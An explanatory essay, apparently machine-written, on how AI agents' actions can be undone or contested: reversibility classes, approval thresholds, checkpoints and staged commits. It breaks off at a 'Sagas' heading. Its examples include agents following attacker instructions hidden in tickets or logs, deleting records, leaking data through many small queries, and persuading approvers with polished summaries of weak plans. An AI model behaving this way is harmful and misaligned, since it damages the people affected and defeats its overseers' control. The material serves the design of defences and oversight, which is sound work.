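# Making the actions of AI agents reversible and open to challenge

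## What it means to reverse or contest an agent's action

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by operating other software. Agents edit files, change bookings, pay refunds, suspend accounts and send messages, often with nobody watching each step. When an agent does something wrong, someone may be able to reverse the action, either by putting things back as they were or by making up for the damage. The people affected may also be able to contest it, which means asking someone with the power to change it to review it. Database engineers have studied reversal for decades, and lawyers and administrators have worked on contest for much longer. Both kinds of work apply to agents, because a single command can alter a record and harm a person who has never heard of the agent.

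### Models, harnesses, operators and affected people

NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. The model only produces text, including tool calls, which are requests to run a command, query a database, charge a card or send an email. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, checks each call against the agent's permissions, pauses for approval if configured to, and runs the call. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that credentials, logs and snapshots (saved copies of an earlier state) are part of the harness and that none of them belongs to the model alone. So a mistake that one company can undo in a minute may be permanent at another running the same model.

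The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can change its permissions. An affected person is anyone who bears the effects of an action, whether or not they use or control the agent. A programmer is both when their agent deletes their own work. Often the two are strangers, as when a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel, an example Shi and DiFranzo mention. The operator may then have a complete technical log, while the passenger has received no notice, has no reference number and knows of no way to get the mistake corrected.

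### The agent's memory and the state of the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into two parts. The epistemic state is the information the agent is working from, which consists of its instructions, the results of earlier tool calls and its own reasoning. The harness can always cut this data back to an earlier point. The world state is whatever the agent's actions have changed outside it, and how much of that anyone can roll back depends on the action. A more capable model does not help, because better planning cannot unsend a delivered email. The paper concludes that the problem can be reduced only by redesigning the tools or moving the irreversible steps to later in the task. NIST drew a similar line in its inquiry into agent security, which MeriTalk reported was limited to agents whose actions can create "persistent changes outside of the AI agent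 system itself".

In ADK, Google's toolkit for building agents, a user who has made requests A, B and C can rewind to the moment before B. According to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, this restores the session's own data and removes B and C from the model's input, but the developer must restore any outside system that a tool has changed.

Rewinding only the agent can make matters worse, because an agent with no memory of a payment may make it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews demonstrations of rollback failures, including this kind of double payment. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, adds that an outside commitment often cannot literally be undone, because the agent does not own it. The 435 works coded for the survey focus more on how agents accumulate and retrieve state than on how to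 govern or recover it.

### Restorable, compensable and irreversible actions

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) distinguishes "protected" actions, which a database can and must undo if a transaction fails, from "real" actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane wing, which nobody can undo once they have happened. After a transaction has gone through, people can change its effects only with further transactions, as when an employer who has underpaid someone pays the missing sum. Gray called these compensating transactions and counted legal redress among them.

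Applied to agents, this gives three classes.

- A restorable action is one after which someone with the authority to do so can put the earlier state back exactly. In the notation of Zhai and colleagues, the action *a* has an inverse *a*⁻¹, and performing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Creating a file is restorable, because deleting the file cancels it.
- A compensable action is one that nobody can erase but that a second action can offset, leaving a limited difference. The second action is the compensating action. An agent that has booked the wrong ticket can cancel it and pay a fee.
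- An irreversible action is one that nobody can either restore or adequately offset, such as disclosing a secret or deleting the only copy of a document.

Compensating for an action requires judgement. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop has to decide whether to give a refund or store credit, whether to cancel the order to the supplier, and whether to keep the customer on the list. The resulting state is consistent, but it may differ from what it would have been without the sale.

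Somebody therefore has to decide whether the remaining difference is acceptable. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sorts agents' tool calls into five levels of reversibility, leaves that decision to the "principal", the actor whose authority to recover is in question. In practice, that is the agent or its operator. The customer who wanted cash and got store credit has no say, so an operator can honestly classify an action as "compensated" while the affected person still considers it unrepaired.

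An action's class depends heavily on circumstances, as sent email shows. Zhai and colleagues list it as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message. Each classification fits some emails, since a correction is enough to fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the leak of a password.

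### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set out what has to hold before anyone can claim that an action is restorable:

1. Someone recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without needing another person to step in.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

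The records needed to undo an action can be missing for ordinary reasons. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves snapshots of files so that a user can rewind its edits. It does not track files that the agent changes through shell commands, and by default it deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after saving the last one. A user may discover either limit only when trying to rewind. Similarly, a user may learn only after closing a browser tab that the text in it is lost. Waghmare and Sufi tested three browsers by closing tabs that held unsaved text in a rich-text editor. None recovered the text, whether they reopened the address or restored the tab.

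Someone can have a complete record of an action without having the authority to reverse it. An agent that cancels a hotel booking may still have the full reservation on file, including the dates, room and price, but only the hotel can reinstate it, and the hotel may have sold the room. Similarly, an audit log can show exactly what a record used to contain without giving anyone the right to change it back.

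Reversing an action is hardest when outside observers have already seen its results. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) built an email store whose administrator could rewind the entire system, repair a fault and then replay what users had done since. If the repair was to a spam filter, messages that a user had already read could change or disappear on replay. Unseen messages could change freely, and Brown and Patterson wanted them to, but the system had to detect and compensate for inconsistencies in anything a user had already viewed.

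Undoing an agent's action can also be difficult when colleagues in the same organisation have since changed the same file or database. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and a second writer change a different paragraph, then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's in all four. Where both had changed the same line, the merge left the file as it was for someone to resolve. A database test had a worse result. Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. These were small tests on invented data, with edits that never overlapped in time, so they show that restoring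 the starting state can destroy later work, but not how often this happens.

### Why reversing and contesting differ

Reversing an agent's action concerns the state of things, while contesting it concerns a person's standing to object. Writers differ on what contestability covers. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it narrowly, as giving people information on which they can base a demand to revoke a decision already made about them, and counts demands for review, correction or a rerun as forms of revocation. It contrasts this with a broader account by Alfrink and colleagues, who want human intervention to be possible within a continuing relationship between the people subject to decisions and those who control the system. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes the procedure: an accessible way to challenge an outcome, an impartial reconsideration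 on a set timetable, and an explanation and remedy at the end.

Information alone only enables a person to challenge an agent's action. The action is fully contestable when an affected person can challenge it, someone with the power to change it reviews the challenge, and a successful challenge brings a remedy. An action can meet or fail this standard whether or not anyone can restore the earlier state.

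| | The affected person can contest it | The affected person cannot contest it |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can restore the earlier state** | An agent locks a customer's account by mistake. The customer appeals and a reviewer unlocks it. | An agent overwrites client records. The operator restores the database overnight, and the clients never learn of it. |
| **Nobody can restore the earlier state** | An agent sends a patient's diagnosis to the patient's employer. The patient complains and wins damages, but the employer still knows. | An agent deletes the only copy of a former customer's photographs. The company takes complaints only from current account holders. |

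Published work on agents rarely describes either remedy clearly. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents on systems that act for people, 46 of them research papers. They found a clear account of the tools in 40, of recovery in 2 and of contestability in 1, and that one was about contestable AI in general. A single coder did most of the work. Companies may also have controls that they do not publish, so the counts cover only what an outsider can find out. That is still a serious limit for the people affected, because they are outsiders too.

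### An innocent seller

Suppose an online marketplace runs an agent that looks for fraud, and the agent flags an innocent seller. Within minutes, it suspends the seller's account, holds a payout of 4,000 euros, cancels twelve open orders, refunds the buyers and emails them to say why, and reports the seller to a fraud list that several marketplaces share. The marketplace is the operator, and the seller and the twelve buyers are affected people.

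The account's status is restorable after the suspension, since the marketplace knows the old status and can set it back, but the marketplace can only compensate for sales lost in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme is stricter and classes changes to access as hard to recover from. The payout hold is also restorable, because the money never left the marketplace and can still be released. Interest can cover a short delay, but it will not cover much of the loss if the seller missed a payment to a supplier and lost the supplier.

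Cancelling the orders is compensable. The marketplace has full records of all twelve, but it has no authority to charge the buyers again without their consent, and some will have bought elsewhere. It can invite the buyers to reorder, and it can pay the seller for lost profit.

The emails cannot be reversed, because twelve people have already read that the seller may be a fraudster, and a correction reaches them only after they have formed a view. The report to the fraud list also becomes irreversible once another marketplace has read it and closed the seller's account there. Until then, the first marketplace might be able to restore the earlier state, if the list allows members to withdraw a report.

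The seller can see the suspension and the missing money straight away, but doesn't learn about the fraud list from anything in the sequence. The seller is therefore least likely to contest the fraud list, which does the most lasting harm.

### Four views and the questions that divide them

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, says the risk from an agent's failures depends on the stakes of its actions, how reversible they are, and what the agent's architecture lets it do. People who agree on this still disagree about how to protect the seller. Some would have the agent ask a person first, so that a fraud analyst looks at the case before the emails and the report go out. Others would let the agent act at once and focus on undoing its mistakes quickly. A third group would limit the damage any mistake can do, for instance by giving this agent no access to the fraud list. A fourth group thinks the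 seller needs notice, a reviewer with real power, and a remedy, however well the other protections work.

The choice among them turns largely on five questions:

- Can software tell in advance that an action is irreversible? If it cannot, nobody knows which actions need approval and which are safe to undo later.
- Do people who are asked to confirm an action catch the harmful ones, or do they click through?
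- How often does anyone repair the damage when an agent fails?
- Does the law on automated decisions, above all Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), cover what agents do?
- Can a complaint still change the outcome by the time someone reviews it?

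## The case for asking a person before risky actions

The main argument for confirmation, in which an agent pauses for a person's approval, is that some harms can't be undone. If a marketplace's agent sends another marketplace a fraud report on an innocent seller, nobody can take the report back once it has been read, so a person can prevent the harm only by checking the report before the agent sends it. Pillar Security's *Irreversible Agent Actions Without Rollback Path*, an entry in a vendor's catalogue of security risks, gives the example of an agent that misreads a support ticket containing an attacker's instructions and deletes customer records that have no backup. An employee who saw the request first could have stopped the deletion.

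The argument also depends on the person being likely to decide better than the agent, usually because the person knows more about purpose and context. The marketplace's agent might see a sudden jump in orders on an account with new bank details, while a fraud analyst might know that a newspaper recently featured the seller and that the seller's old bank has just closed. An employee asked to approve deleting "old test data" may recognise a folder that the legal team is keeping for a lawsuit. A reviewer who knows only what the agent shows them has much less to add.

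### From a calendar assistant to agents that spend money

The idea of asking a person before acting is older than language models. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out when software should act by itself, ask the user or do nothing. LookOut, Horvitz's test system at Microsoft, read the emails a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If wanted help has benefit B and unwanted help does harm H, acting is better than doing nothing when the probability that the user wants help is above H/(H + B). For example, if unwanted help does nine times as much harm as wanted help does good, the software has to be more than 90% sure that the user wants help.

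Asking does less harm than a wrong action but is more trouble for the user than taking the right action without asking. A system that can ask therefore has two thresholds for how likely it is that the user wants the action. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one. Users could set both. A wrong guess usually just opened an unwanted calendar window, so Horvitz was mostly concerned with interruptions.

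OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) proposed that users authorise actions where even a small chance of error is unacceptable, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction. For actions that are easier to reverse, it suggested a ledger that users could read afterwards. Partnership on AI's 2025 report on failure detection proposed also using software that monitors an agent and halts it or calls in a person when something looks abnormal. The report's lead author, Srikumar, later argued in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that relying on constraints alone means assuming people can predict how an agent will fail, and that monitoring is for the failures they can't predict.

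Companies have built similar confirmation steps into their products. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes sorting the actions of Operator, an early web-browsing agent, by how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse it, with safeguards such as explicit confirmation for purchases. In its current guide, OpenAI asks developers to keep users in control of purchases, destructive changes and the sending of data, and counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it. According to the software vendor Spur, ChatGPT Work, which replaced ChatGPT's agent mode in July 2026, asks users before making bookings or payments.

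Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for the browser agent. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In automatic mode, the default in the newer version, Claude checks each action, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user when needed. In the third mode, it skips approvals. In every mode, however, Claude needs explicit permission to grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information into websites, and it may not make purchases or permanently delete files.

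Automatic mode is part of a move away from asking people about routine steps. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an option in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a second agent approves or denies actions that would reach outside Codex's restricted workspace. Previously, users had to choose between frequent prompts and full access. Human approval may also be less common than the guidance suggests. Only 7 of the 35 participants in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who develop agents, had built in steps for users to confirm, approve or revise actions.

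### When asking is worth the cost

Whether an agent should ask depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
- *L* is the loss that remains after any recovery.
- *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action.
- *c* is the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and any delay.

Asking prevents the loss only when the action is wrong and the reviewer notices, so on average it saves *p* × *d* × *L*. The agent should ask when

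*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Dividing both sides by *d* shows that the agent should ask when the expected harm (*p* × *L*) exceeds *c*/*d*, the confirmation threshold.

The table gives an example with invented figures, in which asking a person costs 2 dollars, a poor reviewer catches 13.6% of wrong actions, and a good reviewer catches 89%.

| Loss if the action is wrong | Reviewer's catch rate | Ask if the chance of error is above |
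|---|---|---|
| 10,000 dollars | 13.6% | about 0.15% |
| 10,000 dollars | 89% | about 0.02% |
| 50 dollars | 13.6% | about 29% |
| 50 dollars | 89% | about 4.5% |

The first row is the best argument for confirmation. Even a reviewer who misses most mistakes is worth the 2 dollars a review costs when a mistake would lose 10,000 dollars and the agent is wrong once in 500 tries. When a mistake would lose 50 dollars, asking the same reviewer costs more than it saves unless the agent is wrong more than about 29% of the time.

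Being able to undo a mistake lowers *L*. Suppose losing a set of records would cost 10,000 dollars, and a backup restores them 99% of the time at a cost of 50 dollars in staff time. Then *L* is 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 150 dollars, and with the poor reviewer the agent needs to ask only if its chance of error is above roughly 10%. Two thirds of the 150 dollars comes from the 1% of cases in which the backup fails, so an operator who has never tested the backup can't rely on the figure.

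*L* also has to include other people's losses. If a wrong fraud report costs the marketplace $50 in commission and the seller $10,000 in sales, a marketplace that counts only its own loss will use the third row of the table when it should use the first.

Reviewers also block good actions. Let *f* be the chance that a reviewer refuses a correct action and *G* the value lost when that happens. The rule becomes

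*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*.

If the reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of good actions and each refusal costs 40 dollars, then asking about a good action costs 4 dollars on average instead of 2. With the poor reviewer, the threshold rises from about 0.15% to 0.29% for a 10,000-dollar loss, and from about 29% to 45% for a 50-dollar loss.

The rule changes more if the reviewer takes over the decision instead of approving or blocking it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can hand its task to a senior one. At the last step, the junior should hand over the task only if its chance of being right is below *q* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the senior's chance of being right. If the senior is right 95% of the time, a junior that is 96% sure should keep the decision, however large the loss. A person who can only approve or block would still be worth asking in that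 case, because a mistaken refusal loses *G*, not *L*.

### Estimating the cost of asking and the chance of error

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) divides the cost of asking into a fee for submitting the question, a fee for the person's answer and a charge for each period spent waiting. For a single task, the agent's best policy is to search for the answer itself and ask only after a set number of searches have failed. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a robot can either act on its own diagnosis of a fault or put one question to a person, and the better choice depends strongly on the cost of the question. When a question costs 1 unit, the robot should ask if its diagnoses are right less than 82% of the time. The threshold falls to 59% at 3 units and 24% at 6 units, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

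Asking often has another drawback, which the formula leaves out. OpenAI pointed out in 2023 that people who must approve many decisions have to make each one quickly. Needless prompts can therefore lower *d* for the prompts that matter, and an agent that asks whenever its chance of error exceeds 0.02% will produce many needless prompts.

The chance of error, *p*, is harder to estimate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation. The paper's rule assumes the human is always right, which amounts to setting *d* to 1. Under this rule, a model should escalate when its chance of being correct falls below 1 − *c*/*L*, so if an error is four times as bad as asking, it should escalate below 75%. The models were overconfident in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Some acted on their own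 about half the time when their accuracy was only 53%, while others mostly escalated even when they were almost certain to be right.

Instructions and training helped. GPT-5-mini's choices matched the rule 65% of the time at first, and 87% once it was given the relative costs and more room to reason. A small model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained on the calculation made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated its accuracy. When the prompt didn't, the model made up a number, and its score fell to about 84%. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but the result suggests doing the calculation is easier than estimating *p*.

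### Fixed lists, scores and limits

A fixed list removes the need to estimate *p* for each action. Under *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents to contact people, developers mark irreversible actions in advance, such as deleting a database or transferring funds, and the agent must always ask before taking them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) sorts tools into three risk tiers: low for reading and searching, medium for reversible changes to a user's own data, and high for sending email, deleting and transferring money. If a tool could belong in two tiers, as when a calendar update might move a legal deadline, it goes in the higher one.

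AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends sorting an agent's actions into three tiers: those that run, those that run and notify someone, and those that wait for approval. It also recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway outside the agent, so that they don't depend on the agent to ask for approval.

Lists are easy to audit but crude. A rule that covers every refund treats a 5-dollar refund like a 5,000-dollar one, and a rule that covers every email treats a note to one colleague like a message to 10,000 customers. Limits on amounts and recipients solve much of this problem. In *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a system for controlling agents' access to tools, a language model turns the user's request into limits, such as at most 200 dollars per transfer or email only to one named address. Separate software then checks every tool call against these limits.

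Many designs combine a list of actions with a score to decide when to ask a person. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is to ask if the agent's confidence is low, the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or the cost is above a spending limit. *CATWAY* (2026) scores instructions to a robot and adds the option of refusing. It penalizes carrying out an unsafe instruction so heavily that, other doubts aside, the robot may go ahead only if the instruction is more than 18 times as likely to be clear as unsafe. Refusing outright makes sense where a person's approval would add little protection. Anthropic, for example, bans its browser agent from making purchases.

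### Approving a plan or each call

An agent can ask a person to approve a whole plan once or each tool call separately. If each question costs 2 dollars' worth of attention, approving 20 calls separately would cost 40 dollars. If reading the whole plan costs 5 dollars' worth, approving it once would save 35 dollars and let the person see how the steps fit together.

In the older version of Claude in Chrome, Claude proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use and the approach it will take. The user approves or changes the plan, and Claude then works within it, but still asks before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. The newer version has no plan to approve. In manual mode, the user can allow each action once, allow everything on that website, or deny the action.

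Users approve a plan before the agent has found out much. "Investigate suspicious sellers and protect buyers" sounds reasonable but doesn't mention a shared fraud list. Even a plan that included the list would not specify which seller the agent will report or on what evidence. The user therefore needs to see the actual call, with its final contents, before approving an irreversible step. NHIMG, a journal on machine identities, recommends tying approval of high-risk actions to the task, the plan and the current session, so that an agent can't reuse an old approval for something else.

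Reviewing tool calls one at a time also lets a person correct them. Van Johnson (2026), in *Laravel Magazine*, describes a toolkit in which a reviewer can approve a refund, approve a smaller amount, or refuse it with a reason that the agent can read. Refusing is then less disruptive, because the agent can use the reason to try again.

### What the approver sees

Blake Crosley, a software practitioner, lists four ways approval prompts fail. The user may see the name of a tool without the account or file it will affect, or see the action without the evidence for it. People tire of repeated prompts and approve them to keep the work moving. An agent can also describe a weak plan in confident, polished language. The first two are largely layout problems. The last is harder to fix, because the agent whose judgement is in doubt often writes the summary. One remedy is for the harness to fill in the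 prompt's facts directly from the tool call and show the agent's explanation separately.

Before approving the fraud report, the analyst would need to see the seller's name, the report's exact text, which marketplaces will receive it, and whether anyone can withdraw it afterwards. The prompt should also give the evidence for and against the seller, including any record of two years without a complaint. A button labelled "Run tool: submit_report" gives the analyst none of this information.

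The harness must also ensure that the action it runs is the one the person approved. In OpenAI's sample code for a browser agent, the software rechecks a click just before making it, because the page may have changed since the approval. A record of the prompt is also useful later. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's payment protocol for agents keeps records that can show what information each party saw if someone disputes a transaction.

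NHIMG argues that the approver should be someone accountable for the business outcome, rather than a colleague with broad administrator rights. For the most serious actions, an operator could require two people to approve. Agno's *When AI agents go rogue* describes a similar safeguard, in which irreversible actions wait for an administrator's recorded sign-off.

If two poor reviewers each catch 13.6% of errors independently, together they catch about 25%. When an error would cost 10,000 dollars, adding the second reviewer is worth at least 2 dollars if the chance of error is above about 0.17%. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because two people who read the same misleading summary will tend to make the same mistake, and each may count on the other to have checked.

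### When nobody answers

LookOut asked its question, waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, and withdrew if there was no answer. Treating silence as a no also suits irreversible actions. A practitioner's guide by rkalani1 requires explicit confirmation and rules out treating silence or a timeout as consent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that on long tasks the agent notify the person by email or chat, pause, and resume once they approve.

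Waiting for an answer can also do harm. If the seller really is a fraudster, a payout that goes through while the analyst is asleep may be gone by morning. In the meantime, the agent can hold the payout for a few hours, which the marketplace can reverse, and leave the emails and the fraud report until someone answers. The hold needs a deadline, though, because otherwise the seller could stay suspended without anyone's approval if nobody answers.

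### Small actions that add up

An agent that decides whether to ask about each action separately can miss a large loss made up of small ones. Suppose an agent pays refunds of 50 dollars and there is a 10% chance that it has misread the refund policy. With the poor reviewer, the threshold for asking about a 50-dollar loss is about 29%, so the agent never asks. After 1,000 refunds based on the same reading, there is a 10% chance that the marketplace has lost 50,000 dollars. One question about the whole batch would have cost 2 dollars and saved 680 dollars on average.

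Actions that are each permitted can also add up to harm that isn't measured in money. Du and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeatedly restarts a service because of instructions an attacker has hidden in a log. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes an agent that copies out a set of records through many small queries, each authorised.

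Cumulative budgets address this by counting risk across actions. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), the software estimates the next step's risk of a rare but severe outcome and compares it with the remaining safety budget. If the risk is smaller, the step goes ahead. If they are equal, the step goes ahead and the workflow then stops. If the risk is larger, the agent has to find another action, which goes through the same check.

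RATION keeps several running totals. The agent cannot exceed a limit the user has set, such as at most three emails. RATION also counts tool calls, calls that change data or reach a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. When a task goes beyond what 95% of past harmless runs of similar tasks needed, RATION holds the next call and prompts the agent to reconsider. In tests with instructions hidden in outside content, the whole system cut the attackers' success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest of four benchmarks, and to 1.4% or less on the others.

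RATION sends the question to the agent by default, though Du and colleagues suggest that an interactive product could send it to the user. Each intervention also raises the threshold by 50%, so after five it is more than seven times its original level. A rising threshold is reasonable for a prompt to reconsider, but a cap on losses must stay fixed until a person raises it.

The totals also cover only one task each, and an agent that handles thousands of tasks a day needs a limit across all of them. The marketplace could let its agent suspend 20 sellers a day and require an analyst's approval for any more. If a faulty rule began flagging everyone who had recently changed banks, the analyst would have 20 similar cases to compare before the agent suspended anyone else.

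## The case for letting agents act and undoing mistakes

Asking for approval takes a person's attention for every action, including those the agent gets right. When mistakes are easy to reverse, it can be better to let the agent work, check the result, and undo whatever is wrong. Suppose an agent reorganises 1,000 files, and each approval takes 2 dollars' worth of a person's time. Approving every change separately would cost 2,000 dollars. If 20 changes are wrong, the person might instead spend 100 dollars' worth of time checking the finished folders and 10 dollars reversing each mistake, for a total of 300 dollars. That saving depends on someone noticing the mistakes while the old files still exist.

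Undo also lets an agent experiment. Often neither the agent nor the person approving its repair to a faulty server can be sure the repair will work. An agent that can reverse a repair can try one, see whether it works, and if not, undo it and try another.

### Judging results instead of commands

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed checking an agent's actions after it has carried them out. At the time, people usually checked a model's code or commands before running them. The paper argued that outcomes are often much easier to judge, because code is hard to understand. Someone who asks an agent to rename holiday photographs by date can quickly see whether the folder looks right, but may not be able to tell whether a 40-line script will work.

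They compared judging an agent's results rather than its commands to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe. They accepted that checking the process might be better for an audit report, which makes sense, since a careless audit can read just like a careful one. They called their position "somewhat philosophical" and ran no experiment on whether people judge results better than commands.

A later test in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the argument some support. An agent investigating a checkout fault ran a routine-looking helper command that also added a line to a settings file for remote logins. The agent's request gave no hint of the extra line, but the line was easy to see once the command had run on a copy of the files. Software detected the line and blocked the change, so the test doesn't show how well a person would have done at catching it.

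GoEX kept a table that paired each action with its reverse. If an action had no entry, a language model proposed a reverse, and GoEX recorded whether it worked, so that the model would be wrong about each action at most once. The reverse has to be precise, since undoing a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, requires the agent to delete that message and no others. Developers who needed a guarantee could fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

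For databases and files, GoEX could also test a proposed reversal. To test a database reversal, the model wrote a small stand-in database, and GoEX ran the action and its reversal on that. The same model wrote the action, the reversal and the stand-in, so one misunderstanding could affect all three. For irreversible actions such as sending email, GoEX instead limited the agent's access. If a request mentioned Slack, the agent got the user's Slack credentials but not their bank credentials.

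### Snapshots and checkpoints

The simplest way to undo an action is for the harness to take a snapshot beforehand and restore it if something goes wrong. A checkpoint is a snapshot that the harness saves partway through a task so the agent can resume from there.

How well this works depends on what the copy includes. Some coding agents use Git, a program that records versions of files, but Git's restore command doesn't affect files that Git doesn't track. Chen, Dong and colleagues scripted five tasks in which an agent takes a bad step, and ran 15 trials. After Git's restore command, a median of 73 differences remained, and the task could not continue in any trial. When they added a clean-up command, the task could continue in 12 of the 15 trials. In the other three, the bad step had changed a file's permissions, which Git had not fully recorded.

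Cordon left no differences, and the task continued in all 15 trials. Cordon discarded the agent's changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, compared with 11 for Git's restore command. The whole sequence of bad step, undo and check took longer with Cordon, at 179 milliseconds against 100, because Cordon does most of its bookkeeping before anything goes wrong.

Copying files also doesn't save the state of running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a system for saving and restoring an agent's workspace within milliseconds, notes that the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset their files with Git but lose the state of running programs, such as a debugging session. According to the paper, saving a file-system snapshot takes 10 to 100 milliseconds, while saving a snapshot of a virtual machine, which includes running programs, takes 0.2 to 2 seconds. An agent that saves before each of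 500 tool calls would therefore spend less than a minute on file-system snapshots, or up to 17 minutes on virtual machine snapshots.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, combined checkpoints with an automatic test of whether to keep a change. STRATUS is a group of agents that repair cloud services. It scores how badly a service is doing with the formula

*μ* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*,

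where *A* is the number of alerts, *V* is the number of broken service commitments, *L* is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* set how much each matters. The repair agent records the state, runs up to 20 commands, and measures *μ* again. If *μ* is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. If it is higher, or the service has crashed, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

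In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, installing a faulty version of the software raises the score from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the installation and the score returns to 15. Because each attempt leaves the service no worse than before, no series of attempts can make it worse.

That guarantee holds only if every undo is exact and only one agent makes changes at a time. STRATUS therefore refuses any command it has no undo for, and it replaces some destructive commands with safer ones, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. On two sets of simulated cloud failures, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents across three models. Chen, Pan and colleagues attribute this improvement to its ability to undo and retry.

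The score does not capture every harm, though. If a repair deleted a customer's records without setting off an alert, *μ* would not change and STRATUS would keep the deletion. Customers would also feel the effects of any temporary rise in *μ*, such as the one from 12 to 18, even if the final result was an improvement.

### Transactions and staged commits

A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. To move 50 dollars between two accounts, the database begins a transaction, subtracts 50 from one balance, adds 50 to the other, and commits, which makes both changes permanent. If anything fails before the commit, the database discards both.

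GoEX let users choose how to apply this to an agent. The database could keep the transaction open until the user had looked at the result, which guaranteed an exact undo but could make other users wait. Or it could commit at once and rely on a reverse command written by the model, which let other users keep working, but the reverse command might fail.

A transaction in one database doesn't cover an email or a payment through another company. A staged commit extends the idea by preparing outside actions and releasing them only after a check. Cordon does this in three steps:

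1. **Prepare.** The agent's file changes go into a private copy, which the agent sees as the real thing. Messages and other outside actions go into an outbox.
2. **Check.** Cordon examines the whole task, including where the information in each message came from.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the check passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards them.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. Suppose an agent reads a log that contains a password, summarises it, and prepares to post the summary to a team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable, and the summary may not repeat the password word for word, but Cordon's record of sources shows that the post is based on a file that contains a secret.

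Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that would each end in a harmful action, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent carried out all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, though the team had built the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for. On two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. When every staged risk was sent to a person who approved it, the average time for a risky task rose from 26 to 31 seconds.

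Holding back every outside action can stop an agent from continuing its task. For example, an agent planning a trip needs the hotel's real answer before it can choose a flight. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds back only some actions. It makes refundable bookings immediately and cancels them if the task fails. It holds emails and money transfers until the whole task is ready to commit, and reports them to the agent as queued.

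To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 cases in which an agent tried to send an email but the task then failed or became out of date. Atomix let out none of these emails. A system that relied on compensating actions let out 400, because it could respond only after an email was sent. One that restored a checkpoint and retried let out 200. All three systems delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. But Atomix let out 300 of the 500 unwanted emails when the researchers deliberately labelled the email tool as something other than irreversible, so the method depends on correct labels.

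Atomix had less of an advantage at recovering from faults. In a simulation of retail customer service, the researchers gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving unwanted changes behind, compared with 16 (53%) for restoring a checkpoint. The rates for the other six methods were between 0% and 7%.

### Sagas

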